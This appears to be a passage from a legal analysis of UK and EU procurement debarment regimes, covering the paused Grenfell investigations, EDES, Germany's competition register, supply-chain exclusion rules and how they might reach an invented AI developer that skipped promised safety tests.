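The template for the Cabinet Office's *Debarment List* has columns for the supplier's name, its registration numbers and the exclusion ground. On 3 August 2026, the Ministry of Defence (2026) said in reply to a freedom of information request that no supplier was on the list. The request followed evidence to a parliamentary committee in which a senior defence official had described debarment as a power of the ministry. The ministry replied that it does not debar suppliers itself and can only notify the DRS.

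There is no sign that a minister has added a supplier since, so the list was probably still empty in early December.

An empty list does not prove that the regime has failed, because it is young, investigations take time, and the law gives suppliers several chances to respond. Referrals through one route have also been few. The Cabinet Office's *Public Procurement and Oversight Progress Report 2025/2026* (2026) records that the service that hears complaints about public buying passed only seven enquiries to the DRS in a year, though the DRS also receives referrals directly. But the government began seven investigations in the regime's first weeks, with strong public support and extensive published evidence, and it has not finished any of them.

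### The Grenfell investigations

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people in June 2017. The flames spread through combustible cladding that builders had recently fitted to the outside. A public inquiry published its final report in September 2024.

On 26 February 2025, two days after the new Act took effect, the Cabinet Office minister Georgia Gould announced in *Procurement Act 2023 supplier investigations* (2025) that the government would investigate, on the ground of professional misconduct, seven organisations that the inquiry had criticised. They were the cladding maker Arconic, the insulation maker Kingspan, Saint-Gobain (for the actions of Celotex, an insulation company it had owned), the fire testing company Exova, the main contractor Rydon, the cladding subcontractor Harley Facades and the architects Studio E.

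No other debarment case comes as close to an AI safety failure. The inquiry found that makers of the cladding and insulation had manipulated fire tests and misled customers about the results. Celotex added fire-resistant boards to a test and left them out of its description. Kingspan kept using a 2005 test result after it changed the product. A dishonest AI developer could easily do the same by altering a model's test conditions without saying so or by advertising a new model with an old model's score.

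The investigations soon conflicted with the criminal case. The BBC's *Investigation into bans for Grenfell firms paused* reported that the government had not consulted the police or the Crown Prosecution Service beforehand, and that the police learned of its plans from the media. In May 2025 the police and the CPS formally invited the government to consider a pause because they feared that the investigations might prejudice a trial.

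Pat McFadden, the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, agreed on 10 July and paused all seven investigations, without reaching any conclusion, until the criminal investigation and any prosecutions end (McFadden, 2025, *Procurement Act 2023 investigations*). Grenfell United, which represents bereaved families and survivors, called the decision "a disgrace" and accused the government of failing to do basic checks.

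On 30 September 2026 the police announced that they had given prosecutors their full files, according to Reuters' *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026). Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people* reported that the possible offences include corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, health and safety offences and fraud. Prosecutors have promised charging decisions before 14 June 2027, the tenth anniversary of the fire. Any trials would come after that, so the debarment cases could easily stay on hold until the end of the decade.

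### Whether the cases could restart

Time limits may make it difficult to resume the investigations in their present form. If ministers first learned of the misconduct from the inquiry's report, the three-year limit expires in September 2027 and the five-year limit in September 2029. The companies could argue that time started running much earlier, because witnesses described the product tests at public hearings in 2020 and 2021. The government could answer that the report was a new event, as a regulator's ruling would be. But a public inquiry has no power to decide anyone's civil or criminal liability, and no court has considered whether its findings count as a ruling under the Act.

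Convictions would avoid the problem, because a conviction is a separate event with its own five-year period. Corporate manslaughter and fraud are also mandatory grounds for exclusion. McFadden presumably meant this when he suggested that convictions might allow stronger action than the government could take in 2025. If the trials end in acquittals, or prosecutors bring no charges, the government could be left with a misconduct case too old to use.

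### What buyers can do during the pause

McFadden stressed that buyers could still make their own decisions about the seven companies. The solicitor Nicola Cullen, in *Grenfell and debarment*, argues that the position is uncertain in practice. On her reading, the professional misconduct ground does not apply because no court or regulator has made a finding, and the poor performance ground does not apply because the companies have had no chance to improve.

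Cullen is probably wrong about misconduct. Paragraph 11 does not require a ruling, and a buyer could base its own finding on the inquiry's evidence. The finding would have to rest on more than an allegation, and the buyer would also have to find that the problem is likely to recur under the company's present management. Her practical point is much stronger. A council with a small legal team will hesitate to reach a conclusion about a large manufacturer when the Cabinet Office has put off doing so. She reports that some buyers may be tempted to mark down a risky bidder's tender instead of excluding the bidder, and rightly warns that this would be unlawful.

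Buyers of AI could face the same delay. If one of Tarnfield's models contributed to several deaths, the police would probably investigate, and the DRS would probably wait for them to finish. If Tarnfield had lied about its testing but nobody had been hurt, the DRS might be free to act within a year. The system may therefore be slowest in the cases that worry the public most. The pause protects the criminal trial, whose collapse would be worse for the victims than a late debarment, but buyers cannot count on the list soon after an AI disaster.

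### EDES: the EU's own budget

Directive 2014/24/EU does not create a list of excluded suppliers. A ministry in Warsaw can exclude Tarnfield without anyone in Lisbon finding out.

The EU does have a central system, the Early Detection and Exclusion System (EDES), for contracts and grants that it funds from its own budget, such as software contracts for the Commission or research grants to a university's industrial partner. Its rules are in the EU's Financial Regulation, which Parliament and the Council rewrote in 2024. An exclusion applies across the EU's institutions and agencies but does not bind national buyers spending their own money.

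The Financial Regulation defines grave professional misconduct more fully than the directive does. Its definition covers breaking applicable laws, regulations or the ethical standards of one's profession, as well as other wrongful conduct that affects professional credibility and shows intent or gross negligence. Its examples include misrepresenting information in a tender or while carrying out a contract, violating intellectual property rights and trying to obtain confidential information.

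The reference to "applicable laws" is the most useful part for AI. A developer that breached Article 55 of the AI Act would have broken a law that applies to its main business, so the EU could rely on the wording of the exclusion ground instead of arguing from cases about insurance and postal services. A developer's breach of its own safety framework fits less neatly, because the Financial Regulation refers to the standards of a profession. A company's own policy fits more easily under the UK Act, which refers to standards "applicable to the supplier". A secret breach could still count as wrongful conduct.

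The ground normally requires a final judgment or a final administrative decision. A Commission fine under the AI Act should qualify once the developer has lost its appeal or the time for appealing has passed. Without a final decision, the department or agency that wants to exclude the company has to ask a panel for a recommendation. The panel has an independent chair, two permanent members from the Commission and one member from the requesting department or agency. It hears the company, considers the facts that auditors or investigators have established, and recommends whether to exclude the company and for how long. The department or agency then decides.

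Under EDES, an exclusion for grave professional misconduct can last up to three years. The EU can also impose a penalty of 2% to 10% of the contract's value and publish the company's name to deter others. British buyers, by contrast, may not exclude a supplier to deter others.

A company can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, which has wider powers than a British court has in a debarment appeal. The General Court can cancel, shorten or lengthen the exclusion, and cancel, reduce or increase the penalty. A developer that thought the panel had misunderstood a safety test could therefore argue about the test as well as the law.

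The EU has used EDES far more than the UK has used its list. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, reported in 2022 that fewer than 500 exclusions were in force at the end of 2020. More than nine in ten were for insolvency or similar financial trouble, and very few were for misconduct of any kind. None appears to have involved AI safety.

From 2028 EDES will also protect EU money that member states manage, such as regional development funds, but mainly against companies guilty of fraud, corruption and comparable offences. A breach of the AI Act would not normally count as a comparable offence.

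Using EDES against an AI developer would also be awkward if the Commission were the customer, because it would have fined the company as its regulator and would employ three of the panel's four members. The independent chair helps, but a department that wanted to exclude Tarnfield would still do well to wait until the General Court had confirmed the fine.

### Germany's competition register

Some member states keep their own registers. The Federal Cartel Office runs Germany's *Wettbewerbsregister* (competition register), but most of the offences the register covers are unrelated to cartels.

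A final conviction or final fine for an offence listed in a statute triggers an entry. These offences include bribery, money laundering, human trafficking, tax evasion, fraud against public funds, illegal employment and breaches of minimum wage law. A cartel fine counts if it is at least €50,000. Prosecutors and other authorities must report these decisions, and the company then has two weeks to object before the Cartel Office makes the entry. An individual's offence puts the company on the register only if that person had a management role in it.

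Since June 2022 German buyers have had to consult the register before awarding contracts above a certain value. The buyer itself decides whether to exclude a listed company, applying the ordinary exclusion rules, so it must normally do so if the offence is a mandatory ground. Entries expire after three or five years, depending on the offence. A company can have its entry deleted earlier if it convinces the Cartel Office that it has reformed, and buyers are then not allowed to hold the offence against it.

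The early deletion procedure is the part worth copying for AI. One specialised office examines the company's reforms, and its approval binds every buyer in the country. If the office refuses, the company can still try to persuade an individual buyer that its reforms are sufficient.

The triggers are much less useful, because they do not appear to include fines under the AI Act or professional misconduct in general. Tarnfield could go on the register if a court convicted its head of sales of defrauding a ministry with false test results. But if the Commission fined Tarnfield €25 million for skipping the weapons tests, a buyer would find no record of the fine there. Adding AI Act fines to the statute would be a small change and would create no extra work for buyers, who already have to search the register.

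A member state would find it harder to copy a list that takes the exclusion decision away from buyers. In *Infraestruturas de Portugal*, the Court of Justice held that Portugal could not give only its competition authority the power to decide on an optional exclusion ground. Germany's register avoids this problem because it provides the facts and leaves the decision to the buyer.

### Whether a central body would judge AI safety better

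A central body should be better than a single buyer at establishing technical facts, because it can hire people who understand evaluations, spend months on one company and compare it with competitors. Jenner & Block's *UK Government Suppliers Need to Mind Their Ps and Qs* describes one aim of the UK regime as removing duplicated screening. That aim suits AI well, since a few developers sell much the same models to everyone. If 200 councils each asked Tarnfield for its weapons test records, its lawyers would probably send them all the same cautious reply.

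The DRS has the legal tools for this work, but it has no published source of AI expertise and has not yet completed a case.

Individual buyers are better placed than a central investigator to judge their own contracts. The investigator cannot know that one council has a lawyer check every summary while another sends the model's letters straight to tenants. A buyer's mistake also does less damage, because a developer wrongly excluded by one council loses one contract, whereas a developer wrongly put on the debarment list could lose most of its public business in the country.

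It is harder to say which of them would be more willing to act. A minister who wants a developer's investment, and whose government has signed a memorandum of understanding with it, has reasons to be lenient. A council in Leeds does not have those reasons, but it fears being sued and may have no other product to buy. The minister's bias is more dangerous because it would affect every buyer, but it is also easier to see. A minister who found Tarnfield excludable and declined to list it would normally have to publish a report with reasons, while a council that ignored the problem would publish nothing.

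Centralised debarment can be too slow to keep up with AI developers' releases. A developer that releases a model every four months could release six during a two-year investigation, so investigators would do better to focus on who made the decisions than on how well a particular filter worked.

It is probably best for a central body to establish what happened and whether it is likely to happen again, and for each buyer to decide what that means for its own contract. Discretionary listings in the UK already divide the work this way. Professional misconduct is a discretionary ground, so most AI safety failures would be handled this way if the DRS ever took one up.

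The AI Security Institute would have to be careful about its role, because developers let it test their models voluntarily and might stop if its results could put them on a debarment list. The DRS could reduce that risk by using the institute's staff only to interpret records that the DRS had obtained directly from the developer under a formal notice. Tarnfield would then gain nothing by refusing to let the institute test its models, because the DRS could demand the records anyway and treat a serious refusal as a mandatory ground for exclusion.

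## Which companies and contracts an exclusion reaches

Exclusion applies to suppliers, but public bodies often get an AI model from a supplier that did not build it. If Tarnfield never bid for public contracts, a finding against it would change little, even if every buyer trusted the finding.

### How public bodies get their models

In late 2024, 20,000 UK civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that ran on OpenAI's models. Humphrey, a set of tools that government engineers built for civil servants, uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that the government paid for these models as it used them, through existing cloud contracts, so there was no new tender in which anyone would have checked the developers.

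The European Parliament's archive service uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud. In Germany, SAP and OpenAI announced a plan in September 2025 to offer OpenAI's models to public bodies through Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that runs on Microsoft technology. An agency that signed up could have three companies between itself and OpenAI (SAP, Delos and Microsoft), or two if it counts SAP and Delos as one.

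Some developers do deal with governments directly. France's armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral AI, and in January 2026 the UK's technology department chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for the GOV.UK website. Anthropic and OpenAI also have memoranda of understanding with UK ministers, but these are not procurement contracts, and a department that wants either company's model still has to buy it.

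A buyer may not know that the service it is buying uses an AI model. Sanchez-Graells, in *Did you use AI to write this tender?*, quotes a note in which the UK government warns that AI is increasingly common in the delivery of "non-AI" services. The government suggests that buyers "may wish" to make suppliers declare it, which is weak advice for a buyer such as a council hiring a firm to answer its phones.

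Many UK bodies buy through frameworks, which are standing agreements with a list of approved suppliers. An authority must check for mandatory grounds before each contract it awards under a framework, and the Welsh Government says it should consider discretionary grounds too. However, the 2015 regulations still apply to contracts under frameworks that the government began setting up before 24 February 2025, such as the fourteenth version of its G-Cloud catalogue. A council that buys an AI model through one of these frameworks has to use the old test of grave professional misconduct.

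### Managers, parents and subsidiaries in EU law

For crimes on the mandatory list, Article 57(1) requires a buyer to exclude a company if the convicted person sits on its board or has powers of representation, decision or control in it. The directive has no such rule for the optional grounds. In *Mantovani*, the Court partly filled this gap by allowing a director's wrongdoing to count against the company.

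Exclusion is harder with corporate groups because Article 57(4)(c) applies when the bidder itself is guilty of grave misconduct, and several American developers sell to European customers through Irish subsidiaries. If Tarnfield's American parent skipped the weapons tests and its Irish sales company bids, the buyer probably needs more than the parent–subsidiary relationship to exclude the Irish company, such as a shared director who approved the release. The buyer could also look at what the Irish company told customers about the tests.

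### Reliance and subcontracting in EU law

Under Article 63, a bidder may rely on another company's experience or resources to meet the selection criteria, but the buyer must check that company for exclusion grounds. If a mandatory ground applies, the buyer must require the bidder to replace the company. If an optional ground applies, the buyer may require this, and national law can oblige it to.

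The Court of Justice has protected bidders that did not know about their partner's past. JD Supra describes how, in *Rad Service* (C-210/20), an Italian health authority excluded a consortium because a company it relied on had failed to declare a conviction for negligently causing an injury at work. The Court held that the law could not make exclusion automatic, and that the buyer had to be able to allow a replacement, provided this did not substantially change the bid. *CJEU backs automatic exclusion of tenderers*, by Sanchez-Graells, discusses a 2017 case under the older, harsher 2004 directive, in which the Court let a buyer automatically exclude a bidder after the company it relied on had lost a qualification.

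Replacing a model can be easy or close to impossible. An integrator whose software already works with models from three developers can switch in an afternoon. An integrator that tuned its software to Tarnfield's model and earned its safety points with that model's test results would need new results for a replacement, and the buyer may have to treat the change as a different bid.

Under Article 71, buyers may check subcontractors for exclusion grounds, and must require the bidder to replace any that fall under a mandatory ground. Whether a subcontractor that falls under an optional ground must be replaced depends on the buyer or national law. The duty to name subcontractors once the contract is signed applies by default only to works and to services provided at a site under the buyer's direct oversight. If the contract is for software running in a distant data centre, the buyer has to ask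 for the names.

### *Tim*: a subcontractor's breach

In August 2016 Consip, Italy's central purchasing body, sought bids for an optical network to link a data centre serving the finance ministry. The telecoms company Tim named three possible subcontractors. Consip found that one had not complied with the rules on employing disabled people, and excluded Tim, as Italian law required. Tim replied that it could use the other two, or do all the work itself.

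In *Tim SpA contro Consip SpA e Ministero dell'Economia e delle Finanze* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled partly in Italy's favour. The ground for breaches of environmental, social and labour law does not specify who must have committed the breach, so a member state can allow or require buyers to exclude a bidder for what its subcontractor did. But it cannot make the exclusion automatic. Buyers must take particular care over proportionality, because the subcontractor is outside the bidder's business and the bidder may lack the power to control it. The Court found that the Italian rule had wrongly prevented Consip from considering what means Tim had to discover the breach and whether Tim could perform the contract without that subcontractor.

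An integrator that used Tarnfield's model would do well on the first point, because it cannot inspect a developer's weapons tests, and if Tarnfield lied about them, Tarnfield lied to the integrator too. The second point depends on whether the integrator can use another model.

*Tim* is hard to apply to AI safety, because the Court relied on the impersonal wording of the one ground at issue. The misconduct ground refers to a supplier that "is guilty", which points to the bidder. A buyer worried about a subcontractor's misconduct would be safer demanding a replacement under Article 71 than excluding the bidder. Under *Tim*, a buyer that checks one bidder's subcontractors for the breaches at issue in that case must check every bidder's. By the same logic, a ministry that investigated Tarnfield's testing would have to look at the developers behind the rival bids.

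A member state also cannot solve the problem by forbidding long supply chains. In *Vitali* (C-63/18), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an Italian rule that limited subcontracting to 30% of a contract, regardless of who the subcontractors were.

### *HSC Baltic*: one partner's failure

Companies can also bid together as a consortium. In June 2017 the city of Vilnius hired one to build a swimming pool. The lead partner went bankrupt, and the city terminated the contract in January 2020, according to the Supreme Court of Lithuania (2023). Under Lithuanian law, every partner then went on a public list of unreliable suppliers, which could restrict their access to public contracts for three years.

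In *HSC Baltic and Others* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this could not happen automatically. A state may presume that every partner shares responsibility for the failure, but each partner must have the chance to show that it was not at fault. Sorainen, the law firm that represented HSC Baltic, reports that the Lithuanian court then upheld its client's claim and ordered the city to reconsider the company's reliability.

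The EU's General Court applied the same reasoning to contracts funded from the EU's own budget. Beale & Co's *"Guilt by association" in public procurement?* (2025) explains that arbitrators had found a consortium grossly negligent and held its members jointly liable for repairs. The Commission excluded one of them, TP, for two years on that basis. The General Court annulled the decision because the Commission had never examined what TP itself had done.

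If Tarnfield and an integrator jointly supplied a benefits system and Tarnfield quietly removed the human reviewers, the integrator should therefore be able to show that it was not to blame. This would be easier if the partners had divided their responsibilities in writing and the city had copied the integrator into complaints, both of which Beale & Co recommends. But the integrator would not have this defence if its own engineers had noticed in week two that the reviewers were gone.

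### Connected persons in the UK

The UK Act says much more about corporate groups than the directive does. A supplier's connected persons include:

- its directors, and "shadow" directors whose instructions the board usually follows
- its parent and subsidiary companies
- anyone with significant influence or control over it, or over whom it has such influence or control
- a predecessor, meaning a company that became insolvent and whose business in effect passed to the supplier

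Tarnfield therefore cannot avoid exclusion by setting up a clean subsidiary to bid. Some grounds apply even if the subsidiary did nothing wrong. Fieldfisher gives the example of a British company that could face mandatory exclusion because the Commission had fined its foreign parent for a cartel in which the British company played no part. The professional misconduct ground also requires doubt about the subsidiary's own integrity, but that is easy to establish if its only business is selling the model that the parent failed to test.

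An exclusion does not automatically reach sister companies of the firm at fault. Suppose a holding company owns both Tarnfield Research, which skipped the tests, and Tarnfield Sales, which bids. The Welsh Government's guidance says that sister companies are not connected persons unless they fit another category of connected person. To exclude Tarnfield Sales, a buyer would have to show that the holding company was involved, or that someone who ordered the release is also a director of Tarnfield Sales.

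A bidder's investments could also expose it to exclusion. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the latter's restructuring in October 2025. If OpenAI committed misconduct and Microsoft bid for a contract, the buyer could argue that OpenAI was a connected person, since British company law treats a holding above 25% as one sign of significant control. Microsoft could answer that OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's board. Even if OpenAI were a connected person, the buyer could exclude Microsoft only if OpenAI's conduct cast doubt on Microsoft's integrity, and the guidance lets buyers treat a weak connection as a reason not to exclude.

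A bidder has no right to replace a connected person, because changing its parent company during a tender would be impractical.

### Associated persons and subcontractors in the UK

An associated person is a company that the bidder relies on to meet the conditions for taking part, other than a financial guarantor. If an exclusion ground applies to an associated person and the problem is continuing or likely to recur, the bidder becomes excluded or excludable. Before excluding the bidder, the buyer must give it the chance to replace the associated person.

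Buyers have some control over whether Tarnfield's record is assessed. If a council requires only experience of running council software, an integrator can qualify alone, and Tarnfield is not an associated person. But if the council requires proven ability to evaluate a language model for dangerous errors, an integrator without that ability has to rely on Tarnfield's, and Tarnfield's record becomes part of the assessment. The requirement must be a proportionate way of checking that suppliers can do the job, so requiring this ability would be hard to justify for a tool that tidies up meeting notes.

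Section 28 of the *Procurement Act 2023* covers other subcontractors. The buyer must ask for details of every subcontractor the bidder intends to use, at every tier, and check whether any is on the debarment list, which still appears to be empty. The buyer may also ask for more information and look for exclusion grounds itself. If it finds one, the bidder again gets the chance to replace the subcontractor.

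A model developer may not count as a subcontractor. Under the guidance, a company is not a subcontractor if the bidder merely has an existing supply contract with it and does not intend to hand it part of the work. An integrator could argue that it buys access to a model as it buys electricity. That argument is unconvincing if Tarnfield's servers generate every letter the council sends, because Tarnfield is then performing much of the service. It is stronger if a cloud company runs the model on its own machines and Tarnfield only collects a licence fee. If the integrator downloads a free model and runs it in its own office, the developer may not know that the contract exists.

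### Ending a running contract

A developer's misconduct may come to light after the council has signed. Under section 78 of the Act, every public contract includes a right to terminate, and the parties cannot contract out of it. The right applies if the supplier has become excluded or excludable since the award, including because of an associated person, or if the buyer discovers that the supplier was already excludable at the time of the award. If Tarnfield hid its skipped tests and a former employee reveals them two years into the contract, the council can end it.

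The council does not have to terminate the contract. The Welsh Government suggests weighing the time left on the contract, the relevance of the misconduct, the effect on services and the cost of buying again. If the council intends to terminate, it must tell Tarnfield why and hear its reply. It cannot reverse an earlier decision to let an excludable supplier compete if nothing has changed.

The right to terminate is weaker against subcontractors, and depends on what the buyer asked before the award. A council that asked only about direct subcontractors cannot later terminate because of a developer two tiers down. If it did ask about that developer, it must give the main supplier a reasonable opportunity to replace the developer before terminating. The council can avoid a dispute by adding a clause requiring the supplier to name the model it uses and report any change.

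Article 73 of the EU directive requires member states to let buyers terminate a contract if the supplier should have been excluded on a mandatory ground when it won the contract. To terminate for misconduct, or for anything that happens later, the buyer needs a right in national law or a clause in the contract.

### A worked example: from developer to bidder

In March 2027 Tarnfield secretly releases a model without the weapons tests it had promised in its safety framework. Oakmere, an invented cloud company with no ownership ties to Tarnfield, runs the model on its own servers and sells access. Pellworth, an invented integrator, buys that access to build a system that drafts letters to tenants. Pellworth offers the system to a council in Leeds for £3 million and to the city of Rotterdam for €3.5 million. Before either buyer decides, leaked documents prove what Tarnfield did, and Tarnfield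 has changed nothing since.

The table shows what each buyer could do, depending on who bids.

| Bidder | Rotterdam (EU) | Leeds (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Tarnfield | Can exclude it for grave professional misconduct | Can exclude it for professional misconduct |
| A Tarnfield subsidiary | Needs evidence linking the subsidiary to the misconduct | Can exclude it if the parent's conduct casts doubt on its integrity |
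| Oakmere, relying on Tarnfield to qualify | Can require another developer | Can exclude Oakmere if it does not replace Tarnfield |
| Oakmere, qualifying alone | Can require a replacement only if Tarnfield is a subcontractor | Can exclude Oakmere only if Tarnfield is a subcontractor and Oakmere does not replace it |
| Pellworth, buying access from Oakmere | As above, and may never learn Tarnfield's name unless it asks | As above, though Pellworth must name subcontractors at every tier |

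Both buyers are in a weak position with the actual bid, which comes from Pellworth. Oakmere runs the model, so it may count as the subcontractor, while Tarnfield is only its licensor. Neither Oakmere nor Pellworth has done anything wrong. That would change if Pellworth read the leaked documents and still wrote in its bid that the model had passed every test, because Pellworth itself would then have made a false statement.

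Either buyer could avoid this question by setting requirements for the product. If the tender requires a model whose developer has completed certain tests and published the results, Pellworth's bid fails however many companies stand between it and Tarnfield. But the tests would have to be relevant to the contract, and it is hard to argue that weapons tests are relevant to letters about rent.

### Contracts outside the rules

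Since January 2026 the UK thresholds for ordinary goods and services have been £135,018 for central government and £207,720 for other authorities, including VAT. A council paying £25 a month plus VAT per person could give 570 staff a chatbot for a year and stay under its threshold. The EU thresholds are €140,000 and €216,000, without VAT. Buyers must not split a purchase to avoid the rules, but the preamble to the European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) allows a unit such as a school to value its purchases separately if it runs its own purchasing and has its own budget. Forty such schools could therefore each buy the same untested AI tutor below the threshold without any duty to consider exclusion.

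Buyers have more freedom to accept or reject suppliers when a contract is small. A council that is not bound by the list of grounds can reject Tarnfield simply because it does not trust the company, as long as the decision is reasonable and treats suppliers fairly.

Some larger contracts are also exempt. Apart from national security, the most common exemption for AI may be research and development. The directive covers research services only if the buyer pays for them in full and keeps all the benefits for its own use, so it might not cover a jointly funded project to test a model in hospitals. The UK has a similar exemption for research that should benefit the public.

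Free trials are outside both regimes, which cover only contracts "for pecuniary interest". In *Tax-Fin-Lex* (C-367/19), a company offered Slovenia's interior ministry access to a legal database for €0, hoping that the contract would help it win other customers. The Court of Justice held that such a contract is not for pecuniary interest, because the ministry would owe nothing in return. The same applies to a free chatbot, unless the developer gets something enforceable in exchange, such as a right to train on the ministry's files. A nominal price, such as the $1 at which OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to US federal agencies in August 2025, has much the same effect, because it puts the contract below the threshold.

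The rules apply again when the free year ends and the ministry wants to pay for the product. By then 3,000 officials may rely on it, and a buyer in that position will look hard for reasons to keep its supplier.

### Keeping an excluded supplier

Both regimes allow a buyer to contract with a supplier it would normally have to refuse. Article 57(3) of the directive lets member states permit this exceptionally, for overriding reasons of public interest such as public health or protecting the environment. This exception applies only to the mandatory grounds, because buyers can already choose whether to exclude a supplier under the optional grounds, unless national law has removed that choice.

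The UK has a more specific exception, which lets a buyer award a contract to an excluded supplier if one of the Act's usual justifications for skipping a competition applies and one of four conditions is also met. The conditions are that the contract is essential for critical national infrastructure, that it is in a sector on which the country's security depends, that refusing it would harm military or intelligence operations, and that the need is extremely urgent and no other supplier can meet it. The buyer must publish which exclusion ground applies and why the public interest outweighs it.

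Suppose a court convicts Tarnfield of fraud while its model is helping to balance the electricity grid. The grid operator could plausibly say that replacing the model quickly would risk a blackout. The condition about strategic sectors is easier to abuse. The guidance ties it to sectors that are vital to defence and security. A chatbot for drafting press releases is not vital to either, so buying one should not qualify. But now that the government has named AI as critical to national security, a department might argue that almost any purchase from a leading developer meets the condition.

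### Foreign developers

Most leading developers are American, and the United States, the UK and the EU have all joined the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement. For contracts the agreement covers, EU buyers must apply the directive to American suppliers, and UK buyers must give them the same protection as British ones.

The agreement's grounds for exclusion are broad enough to cover safety failures. Article VIII lets buyers exclude a supplier, where there is supporting evidence, on grounds such as false declarations, serious failings under earlier contracts, and professional misconduct or other conduct that reflects badly on the supplier's commercial integrity. But the agreement forbids discrimination. If Leeds excluded an American developer for skipping its tests and kept a British one that had done the same, the American company would have a strong complaint. The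 agreement also forbids treating a developer's British subsidiary worse because it is foreign-owned.

China has not joined the agreement. In *Kolin* (2024) and *Qingdao* (2025), the Court of Justice held that suppliers from countries without a relevant treaty cannot claim equal treatment under the directive. In *Bordering the irresponsible*, Sanchez-Graells criticises the Court's approach and argues that member states could have kept giving such companies basic protections under their own administrative law. UK buyers can likewise disregard a bid because the supplier comes from a country without a treaty. A Chinese developer that bids in its own name can therefore lose a contract without any finding about its safety record, while a Dutch reseller offering the same model in Rotterdam is fully protected by the directive.
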